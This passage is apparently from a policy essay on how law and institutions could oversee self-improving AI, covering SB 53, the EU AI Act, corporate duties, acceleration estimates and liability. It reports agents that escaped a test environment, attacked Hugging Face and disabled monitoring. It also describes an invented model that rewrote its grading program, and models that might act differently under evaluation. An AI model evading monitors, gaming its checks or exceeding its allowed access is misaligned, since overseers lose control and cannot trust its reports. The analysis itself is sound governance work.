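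Agents that leave a closed test environment and coordinate on an unauthorised board have clearly got round some controls. OpenAI could still dispute whether the agents deceived anyone or merely acted unnoticed. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this probably would not help OpenAI, because the test was of hacking ability. A prosecutor would then have to show that the episode revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. This seems quite plausible, since the head of one leading AI company has warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic harm, as the National Law Review reports. But the company decides first whether to report, and the wording gives it reasonable grounds to decide that it need not.

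According to the Assembly's analysis, one amendment narrowed this part of the bill by limiting certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. That was probably a mistake for self-improving systems, because a near miss inside the company may be the only warning anyone gets.

### Employees who report problems

Employees can sometimes give a regulator information that the company would not share. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing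 evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The bill's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training code and notices that an AI system has rewritten the grading program might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation, but a worrying change to the code may not be a violation. Another amendment removed contractors from the bill's protection.

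### Federal law and company law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services can also let companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule or guidance document. Congress could therefore end California's control over internal use by passing a law that pre-empts SB 53.

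Congress could also copy California's approach, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues against that in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group acknowledges that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments but considers transparency alone insufficient.

Federal guidance has addressed human oversight of AI without binding developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises in its risk management framework that development "should cease in a safe manner" where a system presents unacceptable risk, but companies can choose whether to follow the framework. In 2024 President Biden directed the Commerce Department to test whether AI models could automate the development of other models. This directive did not in itself give the department power to stop a company.

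Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that existing corporate law already reaches self-improvement. Most of the leading developers are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have held since *Caremark* (1996) that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks. Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports such risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to risks critical to a company's main business, and the post argues that the safety of self-improving AI could be one of those. For example, directors who let engineers switch off the logs of what an AI system changed would be letting them destroy the information the board needs.

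This duty has the advantage of not depending on a release, a computing threshold or the definition of an AI system. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended it to company officers, so the executive who approves a training plan could be liable as well as the directors. The post also argues that SB 53 strengthens the case, because experiments in self-improvement count as internal use and boards must now ensure that the company reports on it. This slightly overstates the reporting requirement, since the law requires summaries of risk assessments, not an account of each experiment.

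The greater difficulty is proving bad faith. Shareholders of SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used the company's software updates to get into thousands of customers' networks. The court dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. According to the post, no court has applied the duty to self-improving AI, and nobody has brought such a case. The post argues that a claim would be strongest if directors had been told that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead without adequate controls.

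Even a successful claim would involve the public only indirectly, because shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf. But the duty gives directors a reason to ask their engineers better questions, and the answers would leave a record that a regulator or court might later obtain.

### A model that works for nine months and disappears

Applying the laws to a single case makes them easier to compare. Suppose an American company with revenue of more than $500 million trains a model, M, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. For nine months, its staff in California use M to write training code, run experiments and produce data for a successor, N. Nobody outside the company has access to M. The company then deletes M and, a month later, releases N worldwide.

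California's SB 53 applies to M from the start of training. The company's safety framework must cover internal use of M, and under the default schedule the company sends the state summaries of its risk assessments after three, six and nine months. If it decided that an annual schedule was reasonable, it could send the first summary three months after deleting M. The company would never have to publish a transparency report on M, because SB 53 requires one only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

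In Europe, the company would argue that it had never placed M on the market and that nobody in the EU had used it. The Commission could answer that M was essential to N, which the company now sells to Europeans. But if M and its research output stayed in California, the company seems to have the better argument.

The answer might be different if 20 engineers in a Paris office had also used M. The company would then have put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and recital 97 could bring M under the Act. The dispute would be about whether M's work was essential to the company's products. If the Commission won, the company should have notified it of M within two weeks of training passing 10²⁵ operations, when training was only a twentieth complete.

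N's release gives regulators another chance to learn about M. The EU's AI Office can ask for N's technical documentation, which must describe the training process. In California the company must publish a transparency report on N with summaries of its risk assessments, but the report does not have to list the AI systems that helped to build N. By the time N is released, M no longer exists. SB 53 makes companies keep anything they redact from published documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep a model or the logs of its work. If N turned out to have a flaw that began with M, investigators could study N and whatever records the company had chosen to keep, but they could not run M again to see what it did.

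### Who could order a stop

Suppose an official had become worried about M in its fifth month. The table shows what each body of law would have required by then and whether it would have let anyone halt the work.

| Law or guidance | Whom it binds | What it requires | When the duty begins | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | During training for models bound for the EU market; disputed for purely internal models | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal, recall or mitigation |
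| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system | From December 2027 or August 2028, if the system is high-risk | Unlikely to apply to a research agent |
| SB 53, framework and summaries | Large frontier developers | A published framework that the company follows; confidential summaries of internal-use risk | From the start of training for the framework; every three months or on another reasonable schedule for summaries | None in the Act |
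| SB 53, incident reports | All frontier developers | A report to the state on each critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None in the Act |
| SB 53, transparency report | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Published facts about the model; risk summaries from large developers | On or before release to third parties | None in the Act |
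| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | A good-faith effort to learn of serious risks and respond to warnings | At any time | None for regulators; shareholders can sue |
| NIST framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Advice to stop developing systems that pose unacceptable risk | At any time | None |

The European Commission comes closest to being able to intervene before release. Its *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those measures suit a product that customers already have, and with M there would be nothing to recall. The Commission may also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that mitigation measures include limits on what M may do inside the company. The Commission would first have to show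 that M falls under the Act, and its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before any request. If this began five months into M's working life, M might easily be out of use before the argument was settled.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. The Act does not authorise the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or anyone else to halt training or internal use. It does provide for injunctions, but these are to protect employees from retaliation.

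SB 53 can still make a company's promise to stop partly enforceable. A company must follow its own framework, so if the framework commits it to pausing M's work when a test shows a certain capability, continuing would break the law. However, the company can rewrite that commitment. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and the law does not require government approval.

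## Whether institutions can act in time

A power to halt research is worth little if the official who holds it needs two years to use it. Technology tends to change faster than the law, which lawyers call the *pacing problem*. Legislators usually catch up, as they did with cars and aircraft, but they might not with self-improving AI, because the technology could be speeding up.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting earlier often fails. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring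 decisions that are easy to reverse, because some will turn out to be wrong.

AI research is in one respect easier to change than cars were, because only a few companies do it at the frontier and their customers don't depend on any particular way of training the next model. But investors increasingly do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Self-improvement could also leave less time to correct a harm after people learn of it, because a flawed model may already have helped to build its successor, as in the invented case of the rewritten grading program.

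### The argument for acting beforehand

The case that accountability after the fact is too slow for AI research runs as follows:

1. AI systems speed up AI research, so the capabilities of new models grow faster.
2. Public institutions need some minimum time to notice a problem, understand it and act.
3. Some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can reverse a death, or retrieve every copy of a stolen model.
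4. An institution that only judges conduct afterwards will therefore sometimes be too late, so it also needs some control beforehand.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that irreversible harm could occur without a milder warning first. If every new danger first appeared in a small, survivable form, even a slow institution could learn from it. The Medicare breach, which did little damage, was a warning of this kind, but it doesn't follow that the next danger will also start small.

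Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, compares AI development to a nuclear reactor. Each round of splitting atoms takes well under a thousandth of a second, too fast for any operator to control. But a small fraction of the neutrons, under one per cent, emerge seconds late, and operators run the reactor so that the reaction cannot sustain itself without them. This slows the reaction to a pace that people can manage. Pesce sees similar delays in the months it takes to train a model, the years it takes to build a chip plant, and the approvals that people must sign. But he points out that nothing in nature keeps all these delays in place. A company can drop an approval because its competitor has, and models that learn while in use would not have to wait for the next training run.

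### How much changes while an institution waits

The task horizon is one rough way to quantify the problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for *m* months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4).

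| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports under SB 53 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 times |
| Quarterly report | 3 | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| Annual audit | 12 | 3 | 8 times |
| EU AI Act, from political agreement to enforcement on general-purpose models | 32 | 8 | 256 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models | 64 | 16 | About 65,500 times |

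A quarterly report would usually describe models similar to the current ones, but an annual audit could easily concern a model that the company had already replaced twice. The last row covers the period from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, to August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. This is a little unfair to the Act, because lawmakers added the duties specific to these models after the proposal, during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

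The table doesn't describe what happened over those 64 months either. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate 64 months would contain about nine doublings, or growth of roughly 560 times. Future growth of 65,500 times would turn a one-hour task into one that takes more than thirty years of full-time work. Nobody has measured anything close to that, and the trend could well break long before reaching it.

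A task horizon does not measure danger either. A model that can work on accounting software for a week may be harmless, while one with a much shorter horizon could do serious damage if someone connected it to a power grid. Scores also overstate how useful models are in ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

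Laws also go out of date at different speeds. A duty to report deaths makes sense however capable models become. A threshold based on training computation goes out of date sooner, because better software lets a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that rapid progress in software would quickly make such thresholds obsolete. The AI Act and SB 53 both use them.

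### Whether AI research can keep accelerating

A regulator could adapt to a single doubling in the pace of research by hiring more staff and asking for reports twice as often. Keeping up would be much harder if each gain in speed led to another. Whether that happens depends partly on what economists call *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort put into it so far doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data.

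Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, three-quarters of the time the first doubling took. If that pattern continues, all the doublings together take eight months, by which point the model predicts infinite progress. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

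In general, each doubling takes longer or shorter than the previous one by this factor:

2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress stays exponential. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, later ones take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even the slowing case would trouble a regulator, because software would still become about thirty times as efficient in under a year. Eth and Davidson considered this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of the leading models in 2025, including gains from hardware, but the thirtyfold gain would start from systems that could already do all the research.

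The published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson cite earlier central estimates by Epoch of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they put their own best guess for AI software at about 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with enough uncertainty to include values below 1.

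Ho and Whitfill are frank about how weak the data are. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort, although the designers of language models borrowed important ideas from image recognition, whose papers this method leaves out. They also tried a second method, which uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. In continuous annual rates, software efficiency grew by about 1.1, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85, with compute making up about two-thirds of research spending. These figures give

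*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just under the threshold.

### Chips, experiments and coordination

These estimates all come from years when AI companies were also buying many more chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing today's supply might spend much of their time waiting. Ho and Whitfill show that if research depends on labour and compute in proportion to what companies spend on each, multiplying labour alone has only a third of the effect. An *r* of 1.9 then becomes about 0.6, and all their estimates fall below 1.

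Whether compute limits research this much depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can substitute for compute. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that the two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

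A bottleneck can also leave room for a great deal of acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and compute are moderately complementary. In this formula, with a fixed stock of chips, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by no more than about thirtyfold. This supports the sceptics' view that the acceleration must end, but it would overwhelm any regulator long before it reached that limit.

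Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from better data and from a few changes that matter most in very large training runs. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would discover less than past progress suggests.

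There is also a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, even with all the chips they want. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, which would not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers who do not coordinate will repeat each other's work. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people because copies of a model can share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve:

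- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, they impose no extra limit.
- If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

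Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion. But he objects to inferring this, and especially its date, from estimates that leave out coordination, and he notes that researchers have barely studied the missing number.

### How close the threshold is

Most of this debate concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation could already sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

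- the growth of software efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because each roughly triples every year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured well;
- the responsiveness of capability to software efficiency, for which they use 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI in spring 2026. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that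 AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period.

That conclusion is quite fragile. They list estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%. But if AI only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point. The average could also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would be worth about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

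AI might also speed up only the parts of research where a machine can easily check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then hardly changes until AI can make the other step cheaper too.

It may not be obvious when a company crosses the threshold into self-sustaining improvement. The theoretical paper *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how strongly gains feed back into research with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, but the effect can at first be too small to tell from ordinary progress. A company can also speed up a great deal just by spending more, which could be mistaken for self-sustaining improvement. METR's estimate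 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled could therefore reflect either a one-off gain or the start of a self-sustaining one.

In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by no more than this ratio in one development cycle, however much research the company does. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain could multiply by at most 2.25 in a year. With a two-month cycle, the limit would be about 11. This is one reason some proposals would require a delay between models.

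Experts disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* finds that after full automation, progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and possibly more than ten times. If the task horizon doubled three times as fast as in the table, it would double nine times between annual audits instead of three.

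The case for acting beforehand holds even without an intelligence explosion, since at the recent rate three doublings already occur between annual audits. A self-sustaining acceleration would matter most for institutions that plan to speed up gradually, because they would fall further behind every year.

### Institutions that already move fast

A law can take years to pass, but once in force it can let officials act within hours. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, ten days after a data leak from ChatGPT. It used existing emergency powers under data protection law. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

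Stock exchanges act even faster because their trading halts are automatic. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges can track the index continuously and don't need to know why prices are falling. A mistaken halt delays trading by only 15 minutes.

Aviation regulators have a mixed record of acting in time. In January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded many of Boeing's 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. But after a 737 MAX 8 crashed in October 2018, the agency let 737 MAX 8s keep flying until March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157 people. It had the power to ground the aircraft earlier, but it had not understood how dangerous the fault was.

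AI research lacks much of what makes these interventions work. No public index tracks what is happening inside a developer, and a false alarm could be expensive. Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure at the rate Epoch reports, so an order to idle even part of that capacity would need good grounds. A regulator's speed may also matter less than how soon it learns of a problem. The Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach for 83 days, so even an official who could have halted OpenAI's tests within an hour could not have acted until then.

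Some public bodies can slow AI without knowing anything about a particular model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But cancelling a data centre affects the supply of chips years later, and does not restrict how a company uses the chips it already has.

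Pesce thinks insurers are the only institutions fast enough, because they can change the price of cover as soon as they see new evidence of risk. Marine underwriters charged more for unsound ships generations before governments regulated shipping, and some car insurers now adjust premiums monthly based on how a customer drives. Such pricing would work best for frequent losses that insurers can count. Insurers have no record from which to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and they answer to their owners and customers, not to the public. Pesce accepts that the state has to take over at some point.

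### Approving changes before anyone makes them

American medical device regulation offers a different way to save time. A company normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hip implants better than software that its maker retrains every few months, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which covers future changes in advance. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

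Take an invented company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two more makes of scanner.
2. For each change, it sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what score counts as a pass, and how it will inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.
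4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and can refuse it or ask for something narrower.
5. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make a listed change and test it. If the software passes, the company releases it without a new application. If it fails, the company may not release it under the plan.
6. A significant change that is not in the plan has to go through the normal process.

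The FDA does the slow part of its work before the company changes its software, so when the company retrains it, the only delay is running the tests. A similar plan could work for routine changes at an AI developer, such as faster code that should not change the finished model's behaviour.

This approach works less well for changes that nobody can describe beforehand, which include many of the most valuable results of research. A stroke detector has a fixed purpose, so the company knows what to test after each change, whereas a training method meant to make a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. A developer could describe its plans very broadly, such as "improvements to training efficiency". But in the invented case of model A, the harmful rewrite of the grading program would fit that description and pass any test that relied on the new program.

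A regulator could instead specify what an AI system must not change. Pesce suggests that automated systems should be free to make their tests stricter, but should need a person's signature to loosen them and should have no access to the checking program. Under this rule, A could not have replaced the grading program by itself, even if nobody had foreseen how or why it might try. The regulator would only need to know which parts of the process protect against harm.

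This seems the most promising way to adapt the FDA's approach, though it leaves gaps. Pesce's strictest checks rely on mathematical proofs, which don't exist for most of what people want from a language model, such as honesty. Somebody would have to decide whether a new test is looser than the old one or just different. And a model could still learn bad behavior from its training data while every protected part stayed unchanged.

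Changes outside the plan would then be the main difficulty. A medical device company may make few of them, so it can wait for the FDA. An AI developer might make dozens in a month. If each had to wait for approval, research would slow to the regulator's pace. Some people would welcome that, but it would also delay harmless and useful work and put the regulator under constant pressure to accept broader plans. The regulator could shorten the queue by approving each finished model instead of each change, but it would then have to choose its tests before knowing what the research had produced.

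## Who bears the consequences, and whether they bind

A developer has little reason to wait for a regulator's approval unless someone would face consequences for going ahead without it. The company might pay a fine or damages, its directors might lose a lawsuit, or a manager might lose a career. But a court or regulator first has to decide who was at fault, and when AI systems do much of the work, the people involved can plausibly argue that they were not.

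### Whether anyone is to blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought officials should each answer for what they had contributed to a bad outcome, unless ignorance or compulsion excused it. In the invented case of model A, whose rewritten grading program taught two later models to leave out failed checks, almost everyone could plead ignorance. The engineer who approved the batch of changes did not know what the new grader rewarded, and the managers did not know it existed.

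The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make this kind of ignorance unavoidable. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may act on rules that its maker never wrote and could not foresee, so on this view nobody is responsible for the result. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

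One reply is that the company is responsible because it chose to run a machine it could not predict. Courts have long made tiger owners pay for attacks they could not predict, because nobody has to keep a tiger. The National Law Review applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that a company can delegate work to an AI system but not responsibility for what the system does. This argument is stronger against companies than against individuals. It would be harsh to blame an engineer for one change among hundreds, but the company decided how many changes each engineer should approve, and it keeps the revenue.

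OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, instead blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Both accounts could be true, since nobody told the agents to attack, but people decided to test models for hacking ability without the usual safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment.

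California law also bars AI developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), which reports that four nonprofits cite the law in suing five developers. The injured party still has to prove the rest of the case.

Developers' own warnings make it harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen a harm. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not every step that led to it. Having given that warning, Anthropic could hardly claim that an inherited flaw was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that no reasonable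 check would have found a particular flaw. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another passage from the filing, in which Anthropic says that some capabilities may come to light only after a model is in use.

### Suing over an inherited flaw

Suppose that model C, the last of the three in the invented case, leaves a failed brake test out of a maintenance report on a lift. The lift falls and injures a passenger, who sues C's developer for negligence. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than it should have been, and that its carelessness caused her injury.

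The duty is probably the easiest part, because a company that sells software for writing maintenance reports can foresee who might get hurt. To decide whether the company was careless, American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a proper review of the new grader would have cost $20,000, and skipping it created a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million in damage, the expected damage was $100,000 and the company should have paid for the review. In practice nobody knows the probability, so expert witnesses would argue over it, and most people with relevant experience work for developers.

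What the passenger must prove about causation depends on which careless act she complains about. If she complains about the approval of A's change, she has to trace the flaw through two generations of training. She would do better to complain that the company released C without checking whether it reported failed tests, because then how the flaw arose hardly matters. However, the company might have run that check and found nothing wrong, since C might behave differently when it detects an evaluation. She would then have to rely on the earlier decisions.

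She needs records for that. A court can order the company to hand over the records it has, and can penalise it for destroying evidence once it expected a lawsuit, but A may have gone out of use years before anyone considered suing. The logs may also have gaps. California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

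Product liability would spare the passenger much of this. Under strict liability, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The only product here is C, so she could win without learning that A existed. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A European court may presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

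Under the directive, a manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence seems well suited to inherited flaws, and a developer of models that no one fully understands would try it. It might fail, because the developer would have to show that nobody could have found the flaw, and a simple test of C's reports on equipment with known faults might have revealed it.

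None of this helps someone harmed by a model that was never put on sale. In the July attack, Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and the agents were part of an experiment, so Hugging Face would have to base a claim on negligence or on the intrusion itself.

### Damage that nobody can pay for

A company may be unable to pay damages even if the victim can prove their case. This limit also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because the prospect of paying damages makes a company careful only up to the amount it could lose.

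Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, about Anthropic's reported value on its first day of trading (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Suppose also that its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $16 trillion, roughly the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's 2020 estimate of the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. A safeguard that costs $3 billion a year would halve the chance.

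- The public's expected saving is 0.0005 × $16 trillion = $8 billion a year.
- The company's expected saving is 0.0005 × $2 trillion = $1 billion a year, because it can lose no more than everything it has.

The safeguard is well worth buying from the public's point of view, but a company that considered only its own liability would not buy it. Smaller developers have a weaker incentive, since a company worth $50 billion would have an expected saving of $25 million. The gap between the public's interest and the company's disappears when a disaster costs less than the company's total value, so liability can work quite well for a falling lift but badly for a pandemic.

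The example overstates the company's ability to pay. Most of the $2 trillion valuation reflects investors' hope of future profit, which would vanish in a disaster and which victims could not collect. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. In an American bankruptcy, injured people would generally have to share whatever was left with suppliers.

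The usual proposal is to make AI companies buy insurance, as most places do with drivers. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits cite Anthropic's own warning to investors against it: the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for moderate accidents, but the public would still bear the risk of the worst ones, so someone would have to prevent them.

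### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors could insist on safeguards that liability alone does not justify. Cases since *Caremark* have strengthened directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law, and Stanford Law School's post applies that duty to self-improving systems.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) placed oversight under a director's duty of loyalty. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can excuse disloyalty. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the court refused to treat the mere existence of an audit committee as a defence when the committee had failed to act on years of warnings about irregular transactions. In the 2021 Boeing case, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims that the board had no proper system for hearing about aircraft safety and ignored warnings once the 737 MAX was flying.

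By the post's reasoning, directors who knowingly let engineers switch off an AI system's logs could be acting in bad faith. A board that never learned the logs were off would have a governance problem, in the post's terms, but probably would not be acting in bad faith. That distinction gives executives a reason to keep awkward news from the board, although officers now have a duty to pass on warnings in their own area.

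A developer might also deny that the argument applies to it. The post is about systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at making such changes each time, and do so with little human approval. A company whose engineers approve every change could say that its systems do not meet the last condition, even if the engineers read very little of what they approve.

The bigger limit is that only shareholders can bring these cases, and any money usually goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing and not to the families of the 346 people who died in the two crashes.

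Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated mission, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as experts in fields that include AI safety and national security. But under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the board's balancing duty. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

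The trust is not the final authority either. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the board faces little of the usual market pressure. This might protect a cautious management from impatient investors, but it would also protect a reckless one.

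### What a listed company must tell investors

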